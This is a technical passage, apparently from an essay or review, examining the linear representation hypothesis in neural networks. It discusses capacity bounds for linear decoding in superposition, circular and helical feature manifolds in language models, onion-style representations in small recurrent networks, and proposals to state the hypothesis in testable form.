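### The cost of reading with one dot product

If any decoding method is allowed, the answer comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list from a small number of weighted sums. With a suitable matrix *A*, a constant multiple of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions is enough to recover *z* exactly. One decoding method picks, from all the lists that would produce the observed activation, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This method is non-linear, because how it reads one concept depends on which others are active.

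Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs more. For a fixed tolerance, of order *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough, and at least of order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) are necessary. Take a million concepts, 20 of them active at once, and a tolerance of 0.25. The lower bound applies only above a certain tolerance, which is 0.2 in this case. Without the constants, and with natural logarithms, the expressions give:

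| Decoding | Expression | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, sufficient | *k* log(*m*/*k*) | 216 |
| Linear, necessary | (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) | 1,445 |
| Linear, sufficient | *k*² log *m* | 5,526 |

These numbers are meaningful only in comparison with each other, because they leave out constants that can be large. For example, the proof of the sufficient bound for linear decoding gives 4*k*² log *m*/*ε*², or about 354,000 dimensions.

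In this comparison, the three values depend much more on how many concepts are active at once than on the total number of concepts. Doubling the total to two million raises all three by only 5 or 6%, while halving the number of active concepts to 10 lowers them to about 115, 500 and 1,382. A layer can therefore hold a very large number of directions that linear probes can read, as long as few of them are active together. This answers the objection that there are too many concepts for each to have a direction.

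The proof of the upper bound uses random vectors. Each concept gets a vector whose entries are 1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, with each sign chosen by a coin flip, and the same vector is used to write and read the concept. Every vector then has length 1, and the dot product of two different vectors is an average of *d* random signs, which is usually close to zero. If all these dot products are below *ε*/*k* in absolute value, then *k* active concepts can change a reading by at most *k* × *ε*/*k* = *ε*. In the example, this limit is 0.0125. There are about half a trillion pairs of concepts, but the chance that a given pair exceeds the limit shrinks exponentially as *d* grows, so the required *d* grows only with the logarithm of *m*.

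The lower bound has to hold for every choice of *A* and *B*. To prove it, Garg and colleagues study the table *B*ᵀ*A*, which lists how strongly each probe responds to each concept. Showing that some representation vectors overlap would not be enough, because vectors can overlap without harm, as the cat and happy vectors do. The table's diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed *d*. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have high rank. If *d* is too small, some probe must therefore respond noticeably to a concept other than its own.

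The interference from one such pair would not exceed the tolerance, so the proof must show that there are many. Alon's theorem also applies to any large enough group of concepts, which in the example means about 12,300 of the million. Every such group must contain a pair that interferes by more than 0.0125. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are so many interfering pairs that at least one probe must respond this strongly to 40 other concepts. At least 20 of these responses have the same sign. If those 20 concepts are active together, they shift the reading by more than 20 × 0.0125 = 0.25, which exceeds the tolerance.

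A unit in a real network also adds a constant and applies a function such as ReLU. These steps do not improve the bound for yes-or-no concepts, because if the unit's output is positive exactly when the concept is present, the dot product inside it already separates the two cases. The toy models' opposite pairs are consistent with this result because they fail whenever both concepts are present, and the theorem applies only to representations that never fail.

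### Worst cases and typical cases

Garg and colleagues' requirement is strict because the same vectors must work for every possible set of active concepts. The lower-bound proof uses the 20 concepts that interfere most with one probe, but those concepts may never occur together in real text.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks for less. He fixes the set of active concepts, draws all the directions at random, and requires only that the readings are very likely to be accurate. The overlaps then have random signs and partly cancel. Each is about 1/√*d* in size, so *k* of them typically add up to about √(*k*/*d*) instead of *k*/√*d*. Without noise, the sufficient width is

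*d* ≥ (2*k*/*ε*²) log(2*m*/*δ*),

where *δ* is the allowed chance that any reading is off by *ε* or more. This grows with *k* instead of *k*². For the same million concepts and a 1% chance of failure, it gives about 12,200 dimensions. A tolerance of 0.5, which is enough to tell 0 from 1, lowers this to about 3,100, a realistic width for a language model.

The result depends on random directions, and Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show one way trained directions differ. They trained toy networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. When the compression was strong, or when training penalized large weights, the directions for related words clustered. The presence of "December" then raised the reading for "Christmas", which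 was usually correct because the words often occur together. Such a network can work with overlaps that would be too large for a worst-case guarantee, but it may give wrong readings for unusual combinations of words.

Linear reading can also fail badly in practice. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested linear probes trained on the true concept values. With 10,000 concepts, the probes scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 is perfect recovery. A non-linear method that used the true dictionary scored at least 0.83, even on data unlike the training data, so the activations contained information that a dot product could not extract.

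How these results apply to a real model depends mostly on how many concepts are active at once, which nobody knows. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had fewer than 300 active atoms per token, though atoms may not match the model's concepts one for one. With 300 active concepts out of 34 million, Vompa's formula gives about 54,000 dimensions even at a tolerance of 0.5. Fewer dimensions may be enough, especially if most active values are small. Garg and colleagues' lower bound doesn't apply here because it would require a tolerance above 2.

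Elhage and colleagues point out that if each concept is active on a fixed share of inputs, the number of active concepts, *k*, grows with the total. The total can then grow only in proportion to the width, even with non-linear decoding. It can grow exponentially only if new concepts are active on a smaller and smaller share of inputs.

Computing with concepts in superposition requires a larger layer than storing them. The next layer has only one linear probe per unit, so it cannot read a million concepts at once. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarizes a proof by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit that, for a broad class of logical tasks, computing *m* outputs in superposition requires at least on the order of √(*m* log *m*) neurons. Storing *m* concepts requires on the order of log *m* dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, computing a million outputs therefore requires at least about 3,700 neurons,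 while storing a million concepts requires about 14 dimensions.

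## The case that concepts are curved shapes in subspaces

The capacity results treat each concept as a single number along one direction. That suits "mentions a cat" better than "which day of the week". The days form a cycle, and no arrangement of them along a line puts every day next to both its neighbours. Arranging them in a circle does, but that requires two dimensions.

On this view activations are still sums, but a term can be any point on a curve or surface instead of a multiple of one fixed vector:

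*h* = *φ*₁(*z*₁) + *φ*₂(*z*₂) + … + *η*

Here *z*₁, *z*₂, … are the values of the concepts. Each *φ* maps a concept's value to a vector in that concept's own subspace, and *η* is everything else in the activation. Setting *φ*(*z*) = *zv* for a fixed vector *v* gives the one-direction case. The points that *φ* produces as *z* varies form a representation manifold.

### Days and months

Two unrelated one-dimensional features can look like a single two-dimensional one if a researcher plots them together. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define when a feature comes apart. A feature is a function that turns some inputs into vectors. It is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two groups in one of two ways:

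- The groups are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names.
- The inputs fall into two sets that do not overlap, and in one of them the second group is always zero. "Breed of dog" would be like this if each breed had its own axis.

Any other feature is irreducible. Points spread evenly around a circle form an irreducible feature, because the horizontal position limits the vertical position to at most two values, and no straight line contains more than two of the points. Real data rarely fit either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to each.

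Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder tends to learn many similar atoms spread around a circle, because rebuilding the circle from only two would usually require both to be active at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. The researchers grouped atoms by cosine similarity and examined the activations each group rebuilt. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, they found days, months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th for irreducibility. Days and months also formed circles in the larger Mistral 7B. The researchers could not explain why they found so few other interpretable groups.

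They tested whether models use the circles by posing problems such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 day problems and 125 of 144 month problems correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

Engels and colleagues then intervened on the two larger models. They fitted a linear map from the activation on the day's name to a point on a circle, moved that point to another day, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the problems. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a problem about the other day. The result is strong because averaging removed any other trace of the day. When they tried points off the circle in Mistral,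 the answer depended on the point's angle.

However, models may not rely on the circle alone to reason about cyclic concepts. According to *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (2026), they can also do so with the addition they use for base-10 numbers.

### Numbers and character counts

A circle can represent a number's last digit but not its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a shape that represents both in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which solve between 77% and 98% of additions of two numbers below 100. Up to a constant, they wrote the activation for the number *a* as

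*h*(*a*) = *a* *c*₀ + the sum over *T* = 2, 5, 10, 100 of [cos(2π*a*/*T*) *c_T* + sin(2π*a*/*T*) *s_T*],

where the *c* and *s* vectors come from a fit to the model's activations. The first term is a line that tracks size. The term with *T* = 10 is a circle that repeats every ten numbers and so tracks the last digit, while *T* = 2 separates odd from even. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so the authors call the whole shape a generalized helix.

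Circles make addition easy because adding numbers becomes adding angles. On the circle for the last digit, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. In GPT-J, attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between tokens) bring the helices for *a* and *b* to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn this into an answer.

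Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the fit by running a model on a problem with the wrong number, replacing that number's activation with the helix's value for the right number, and measuring how much the right answer's score rose. They compared the nine-term helix with the whole original activation, a nine-term polynomial, and the activation's first nine principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most.

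| Task | Whole activation | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| *a* mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix is the best of the approximations for addition and subtraction, but principal components do better on division, multiplication and the equation, so the models probably store something about numbers that the helix does not capture. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so flexibility alone does not explain the helix's success.

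*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. When a document has lines of a fixed width, the model has to predict a line break whenever the next word will not fit. It must therefore keep track of how many characters the line already has, although the text never states this count and tokens come without lengths. A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985.

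Despite that figure, the count is not represented linearly, along a single direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components were needed to capture 95% of their variance. The count is still linearly accessible, just as one dot product recovers *t* from the curve (*t*, *t*²). Ten dictionary atoms covered the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters.

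Deleting the curve's subspace from an early layer had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the six-dimensional part of the activation with its average value at a different count changed where the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues explain that the extra dimensions help the model distinguish counts and compare them with the line width. To keep 150 positions distinguishable along a single ray, the last vector would have to be far longer than the first, whereas vectors on a curve can all have similar lengths. In one dimension, a dot product just multiplies the count by the width, so it keeps growing with the count and has no peak near the end of the line. With a curve, an attention head can rotate one set of points so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The best match between the two sets had a cosine of about 0.25 before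 one such rotation and about 1 after it.

A follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), suggests that the idealized helix is only part of the mechanism. Training a model to match the helix left an average line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after training on the task itself. Task training barely made the model's curve more like the helix, with the *R*² of the fit rising from 0.18 to 0.19 over counts from 20 to 300.

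### A concept as a metric space

These examples raise the question of why a model's curve has one shape rather than another. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) begins by treating a concept as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. Years form an interval, and the distance between two is the number of years separating them. Days of the year form a loop on which 31 December is one day from 1 January. A concept that is only present or absent is a space with one point.

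They then make two assumptions. The first is that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously. Under this assumption, the representation may bend and stretch, but it must have the same topology as the concept. An interval becomes a curve without breaks or crossings, and a loop stays a loop.

The second assumption limits the stretching. For values a small distance *d* apart, the cosine between their vectors should depend only on *d*, as *g*(*d*²) for some smooth decreasing function *g*. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine *c* are √(2 − 2*c*) apart, and for small *d* the cosine is about 1 + *g*′(0)*d*², so the distance between the vectors is about

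√(−2*g*′(0)) × *d*.

The theorem, which follows from adding up many small steps, is that the length of any path along the manifold is a constant times the length of the matching path through the concept. Distance along the curve therefore reflects distance between the values, but straight-line distance between distant points can be misleading because the line can cut across a bend.

In the GPT-2 activations for twentieth-century years, the points along the curve followed calendar order almost perfectly, with a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99. Colours and dates formed loops in an OpenAI text-embedding model. The day and month "circles" that Engels and colleagues had found in Mistral also rose and fell when plotted in three dimensions.

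Modell and colleagues suggest that curving the representation of a value lets a dot product compute more functions of that value. If *t* is represented by the point (*t*, *t*²), for example, the next layer can obtain either *t* or *t*² with one dot product.

### The Manifold Probe

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, turns this link between shape and readable functions into a method. Any manifold in a subspace of *d* dimensions can be written as

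*φ*(*z*) = *f*₁(*z*)*u*₁ + *f*₂(*z*)*u*₂ + … + *f_d*(*z*)*u_d*,

where the *u* vectors are fixed and the *f*s are ordinary functions of the concept's value. For a circle of days, *f*₁ could be the cosine of the day's angle and *f*₂ the sine. A standard linear probe for the year fixes *f*(*z*) = *z* in advance. The Manifold Probe instead searches for the functions that a linear probe can predict best. Given activations *hᵢ* with known values *zᵢ*, it minimizes

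the sum over *i* of (*f*(*zᵢ*) − *w* · *hᵢ* − *b*)² + *λ_w*‖*w*‖² + *λ_f* ∫ *f*″(*z*)² d*z*.

The second term keeps the probe vector short, and the third penalizes functions that wiggle. Modell also requires *f* to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, since otherwise *f* = 0 would fit perfectly. There is an exact solution, but he prefers an alternating fit, which makes it easier to choose the two penalties:

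1. Start with some function *f* and fit *w* and *b* to predict it from the activations.
2. Hold *w* and *b* fixed, and fit a new smooth *f* to their predictions.
3. Rescale *f* to variance 1 and repeat until it stops changing.
4. Find the next function in the same way, requiring it to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones.
5. For each function, regress the activations on it to get the vector *u*.

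The method gives each function a probe vector *w* that reads it and a representation vector *u* that writes it. It assumes that the concept's value is independent of whatever else the activation represents. For large models, it may need tens of thousands of examples.

Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B with 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. He used half of each set for fitting and half for testing. The most predictable function of time was very close to the year itself, which an ordinary probe had already found, but the activations also encoded other functions of time. After he rotated the first five to make each as localized as possible, they roughly separated the decades, with test *R*² values between 0.34 and 0.44. The best function of location was more predictable than latitude or longitude, the usual targets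 for a probe. After rotation, many of the first 32 functions of location picked out individual states.

In the steering test, he took 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and prompted the model for the release year. At the end of the title he added 100*φ*(*z*) to the activation, with *φ* restricted to three dimensions, for each of 70 target years and at each of 32 layers. He measured success as the probability that the model gave a year within two years of the target. This probability peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade, and was back to the unsteered level by layer 20. Steering hardly affected how often the model answered with any year, except for targets in the 1950s.

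The test shows that the curve influences the model's answers, but not that it is better than a line, because the comparison was with the unsteered model rather than with steering along a single year direction.

### Whether curvature refutes the hypothesis

Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into the claim that every feature lies on a line and the claim that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They dispute only the first. Chris Olah, who helped propose the hypothesis in 2022, replied in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the second claim was the important one and that the 2022 definition had confused the two. He calls a representation linear if features combine by addition and if scaling a feature's vector changes its intensity. A circle can meet both conditions. If its points represent days of the week, moving along the ray from the origin through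 "Tuesday" makes that feature stronger or weaker without turning it into another day. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense.

Under this reply, much of the practice built on the hypothesis still works. A probe for "is it Tuesday?" still needs only one direction, and so does steering toward Tuesday. Steering by a step is different, because no fixed vector moves every season to the one before it. If winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), then moving from spring back to winter means adding (1, −1), while moving from autumn back to summer means adding the opposite, (−1, 1).

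A defender of one direction per concept could treat the circle as two concepts, the cosine and the sine, each with its own direction. The Manifold Probe's formula shows that any manifold in a subspace can be split into functions this way. But the choice of functions is arbitrary, since rotating the axes gives another pair that works equally well, and the two functions can't vary independently. This defense would therefore give up the original claim that nameable concepts have their own directions. Lee and colleagues accordingly count circles and helices as counterexamples to the version of the hypothesis in which every feature is a direction.

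A curve is more plausibly a single feature if the points between the known values also mean something. Olah suggested checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues reported that in Mistral, "very early on Monday" shifted the activation toward Sunday and "very late" shifted it toward Tuesday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama 3.1 8B but found that it means little. The shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the activation by similar amounts. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while steering by the same amount in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. The direction for time of day is therefore almost perpendicular to the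 ring.

With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved toward the centre as the doubt increased, so the gaps between days did not represent doubt about the day either. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed in seven steps. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier seen smooth changes, but they had steered near the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the changes into steps.

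The weekday ring, the best-known example of a curved feature, therefore looks more like seven separate points than a continuous loop. The same may not be true of years or character counts. As Gupta and colleagues note, a concept with only seven values is especially likely to look discrete.

### Circles as a by-product of compression

Seven separate points could also be seven one-dimensional features, one for each day, arranged in a circle. Prieto and colleagues showed how this can happen by training small networks to compress 12 features whose correlations ran in a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions. With 12, each feature had its own perpendicular direction, and they no longer formed a circle. In their networks trained on Wikipedia passages,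 the months also formed a circle, and a linear decoder recovered each month separately with an *R*² of 0.98.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from word counts. Suppose that how often two seasons occur together depends only on how far apart they are, with a score of 4 for a season with itself, 2 for neighbours and 1 for opposites:

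| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Word-embedding methods approximately keep the strongest patterns (eigenvectors) of such a table. Apart from the pattern that is the same for all four seasons, the strongest are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), each with strength 3. Using these two as coordinates puts the seasons on the same ring as in the steering example. The remaining pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has strength 1. Using it as a third coordinate would bend the ring into a saddle, which may be why the month and day circles weave when plotted in three dimensions.

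Karkada and colleagues prove the general result for word embeddings and find that the predicted shapes closely match those in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives the sphere on which language models represent celestial objects. On this account, the geometry comes from the text, whether or not it helps the model. GPT-2's calendar circles fit this explanation well because they do not help the model solve calendar problems.

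The account does not explain some other shapes. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something such as the word "May" is present, from value-coding features, which record a quantity such as a coordinate. They trained a network to predict the direction from one US city to another, using 1,000 cities and showing each pair only once so that no cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, from which linear probes predicted the coordinates of held-out cities with an *R*² of 0.98. The intact network was 98% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 93% when only the map's subspace was kept, and to 22% when that subspace was removed. A network trained on modular addition gave a similar result, with circles instead of a map.

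The character-counting curve also seems to be value-coding. No word states the count, so word co-occurrence cannot have produced the curve's shape. Compression may still affect its details. Gurnee and colleagues show that squeezing many points into a few dimensions, while keeping only near neighbours similar, produces ripples like the ones they observed. The number helix is harder to classify, because models use it to add, but that does not show that learning to add created it.

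Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether a shape matches the pattern in which features occur together. This test cannot distinguish the two accounts for months in ordinary text, because both predict the same calendar order. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months does not help either. When Karkada and colleagues removed co-occurrences between months from their word counts, the months still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" still link each month to its season.

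An experiment could separate these explanations by making the order implied by co-occurrence differ from calendar order. Researchers could swap the month names in a fixed way throughout a training corpus but leave seasonal words alone, so that "August" appears with snow and "February" with beaches. They would then add calendar problems that use the real order, with every starting month and every interval equally common, so that the problems pair all months equally often. A ring in the scrambled order would have come from co-occurrence, and a ring in calendar order from the calculation. The model might also learn both rings in different subspaces, and interventions like those of Engels and colleagues would then show which one it uses to answer. Training wider versions of the model would add a second check, because a ring due to compression should fade once each month can have its own direction,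 whereas a ring that encodes a value needed for the calculation should remain.

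## The case that the hypothesis is false when strong and untestable when weak

Whether a circular representation of weekdays refutes the linear representation hypothesis depends on how strong the hypothesis is. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished a strong reading, that networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considered the weak reading well supported and the strong one probably false.

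Smith's case against the strong reading was mainly conceptual. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he argued that a system can know something tacitly, without any part of it representing what it knows. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. It might choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better expected result. Some variable presumably records the choice, but perhaps nothing in the program records the reason. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so the example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible. Reviewing his post later, he wrote that he should have been more confident and titled it "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong".

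### Storing position as size

A trained network that stores information in another way is stronger evidence. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes one. A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single activation, which it updates at each step. The network in the paper used gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which a gate for each entry of the activation controls how much of the old value the new input replaces.

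The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. While repeating, each network received its own previous output as input. Only one activation passed from the reading phase to the repeating phase, so it had to contain the whole sequence. Networks whose activations had 48 and 64 entries repeated 95% and 97% of new sequences exactly, and larger ones made almost no mistakes.

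Csordás and colleagues expected each position in the sequence to have its own subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the activation and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then ran a network on two sequences and copied the coordinates for some positions from the second activation into the first. If the subspaces were right, the network would repeat the first sequence with the second sequence's symbols at only those positions. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both kinds of subspace passed the test on large networks and failed it on the smallest.

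The gates' behavior suggested why. In a network with 1,024 entries, the gates closed sharply at different times, which reserved different entries for different positions. In a network with 64 entries, the gates all closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the activation with less weight than the last. A symbol's direction then identifies it, and its size shows its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads it by peeling off one layer at a time.

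A single number can encode a sequence of symbols. Let *a* be 1 and *b* be −1, and shrink each position's contribution to 0.4 of the previous one, the factor Csordás and colleagues used in a toy model. The sequence *abb* becomes 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44. This is positive, so the first symbol is *a*. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second is *b*. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third is also *b*. The method works for longer sequences because the later contributions together never exceed two thirds of the current one, so they can't change the sign.

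No dot product can read the second symbol directly. In order of size, the eight possible sequences are:

| *aaa* | *aab* | *aba* | *abb* | *baa* | *bab* | *bba* | *bbb* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

Along the line, the second symbol runs *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, so no single threshold separates *a* from *b*. Reading the second symbol requires identifying the first.

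To test for onions in the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector *e* for each symbol and a scale *sⱼ* for each position *j*. They replaced a symbol by changing the activation *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + *sⱼ*(*e*_new − *e*_old), with *sⱼ* = *gγʲ* + *βj* + *b*.

The numbers *g*, *γ*, *β* and *b* are also learned, separately for each entry of the activation. The three kinds of intervention succeeded at these rates:

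| Entries in the activation | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaled symbol vectors (onion) | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The results in the onion row would not be convincing alone, because the onion method also works on large networks that do have linear subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the method's adjustable scales can imitate gates that close one after another. The case for onions in the small networks therefore depends on the linear methods having failed there, and they could also have failed because the search for subspaces was weak.

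A control experiment makes this unlikely. Csordás and colleagues trained networks that did not receive their own outputs while repeating and so could not peel off layers. In these control networks with 64 entries, the neighbouring-pair intervention succeeded 95% of the time and the onion intervention only 41%. A linear probe scored 89% on the control networks but 1% on the original networks of the same size, and a small nonlinear probe scored 95% and 4% respectively. A probe designed to peel off one symbol at a time scored 97% on the original networks.

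The onion violates linear accessibility more clearly than linear representation. In its idealized form, the activation is still a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of symbol and position. But the vectors for "*a* comes first" and "*a* comes second" point in the same direction, so any probe vector that responds to one also responds to the other. The onion also fails Olah's test that scaling a feature should change only its intensity, because shrinking "*a* comes first" to 0.4 of its size turns it into "*a* comes second".

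One reply is that these networks were small and recurrent. The table supports this, since linear subspaces appear as the networks grow. Even the small networks had enough space to avoid onions, since the control networks with 64 entries solved the task with linear subspaces. Onions also suit only tasks that read a sequence in order or in reverse. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, keeps a separate activation for every token and can use any earlier one, so it has less need to pack a sequence into one vector.

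Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They argue that language models might find similar solutions because they also have to fit an enormous number of features into comparatively few dimensions, but this is still a conjecture. Their experiment refutes the claim that all neural networks represent all features as directions, but it provides little evidence about how often large language models represent features in other ways.

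### Why the weak reading is hard to test

The weak reading, by contrast, is only that some features are directions. One convincing example, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature, is enough to make it true, and no exception found later can make it false. Smith later conceded in a comment that the well-supported claim might amount to little more than "more than zero things are linear".

Lee and colleagues found that most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely implicitly on the weak reading. They argue that this reading cannot be a scientific hypothesis, because no observation would count against it. Evidence for one feature also doesn't support a claim about another, even if the two share a name. For example, Park and colleagues studied gender as the change from "king" to "queen", whereas Templeton and colleagues studied gender bias in sentences such as one about a nurse. Evidence is also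 hard to accumulate, because a language model may be obsolete before researchers finish studying it, whereas physicists can study the same universe for years.

Statistical tests avoid some of this vagueness. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Guo and co-workers, who found that embeddings lined up with attributes such as gender, age and occupation better than they did when paired at random. This does not show that a representation is linear, since many nonlinear arrangements would also do better than random pairings. A better test would need an account of what embeddings look like when they are structured but not linear.

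Victor Veitch, who developed the causal inner product with Park and Choe, had come to a similar view. In his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, he recalls that he soon gave up trying to decide whether the hypothesis was true and tried to work out what it meant instead.

### Naming the model, layer, concept and data

Lee and colleagues propose to repair the hypothesis by making it a claim about one concept at a time. Researchers must name the model, the location in it, the concept and the data. They must also choose a loss *ℓ*, which scores the errors, and a tolerance *ε*. If *h*(*x*) is the activation for an input *x* and *y*(*x*) is the concept's true value, the model represents the concept linearly when some matrix *W* and constant vector *b* satisfy

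average of *ℓ*(*W* *h*(*x*) + *b*, *y*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

over the data. This is a claim about formation, meaning that the network has computed the concept in a form that a linear probe can read. A claim about use goes further. It names an intervention on the representation and predicts how the model's output will change.

Take the familiar claim that a language model trained on Othello games represents the board linearly. In this form it becomes:

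- **Model and location:** the Othello model that Nanda and his co-authors studied, at its fourth layer.
- **Concept:** whether the stone on a given square belongs to the player about to move.
- **Data:** positions from Othello games.
- **Loss and tolerance:** 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, with an average of at most 0.02.
- **Type of claim:** formation.

The probes' 99% accuracy corresponds to an average loss of about 0.01, so the claim is true. For the concept of whether the stone is black, the reported probes have losses between 0.25 and 0.38, far above the tolerance. This is strong evidence against the second claim but does not quite refute it, because training might have missed a better linear probe.

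A matching claim about use could be that if we change the activation until the probe outputs "yours" instead of "mine" for one square, the model will predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. The probe's accuracy is not enough to show whether this second claim is true.

A linear probe for the whole sequence scored 1% on GRUs with 64 entries and 99% on GRUs with 1,024, although the task, data and concepts were the same. A claim of linear formation therefore has to name the model, because here it holds only for the larger networks.

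The repair's formation test checks only whether a concept is linearly accessible, not what shape its representation takes. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku would pass at a reasonable tolerance, even though its representation is a twisting curve. The days of the week would also pass, although Lee and colleagues count the circle they form as a counterexample. The repaired definition therefore makes claims testable but doesn't settle the dispute over curved features. The tolerance also needs to be fixed in advance, since a loose one would let almost any concept pass.

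This repair splits the question of whether the hypothesis is true into many narrower ones. Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why a concept is linear for some combinations of model, layer and data but not for others. They conclude that if a paper assumed the hypothesis to justify a linear method, its observations stand but the justification is weaker. A nonlinear method might have found more than the linear one did.

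### Which changes of coordinates count

Even a claim that names all of these things can be ambiguous. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Louie Hong Yao, Yuhao Li and Shengchao Liu) argues that a claim must also say when two sets of activations count as the same representation. A group here is a collection of reversible changes of coordinates that can be combined, and its action is the rule for how each change affects the vectors. Researchers who allow different changes are testing different hypotheses, even if they all call them "linear".

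The toy layer from the first section shows how the rule can differ between two kinds of vector. Suppose the second entry of every activation doubles. The cat direction changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 1.6), but the cat probe has to change from (0, 1.25) to (0, 0.625) to keep giving the same readings. Their dot product stays 1, but the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. A claim about the angle between the two vectors therefore depends on how the activations are scaled, unlike a claim that the probe reads the concept.

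Yao, Li and Liu sort common measurements by the changes they survive:

| Allowed changes | Examples of what stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any reversible linear map, plus a shift | The number of dimensions that the activations span; whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling and shifts | Angles and cosines; the leading principal components |
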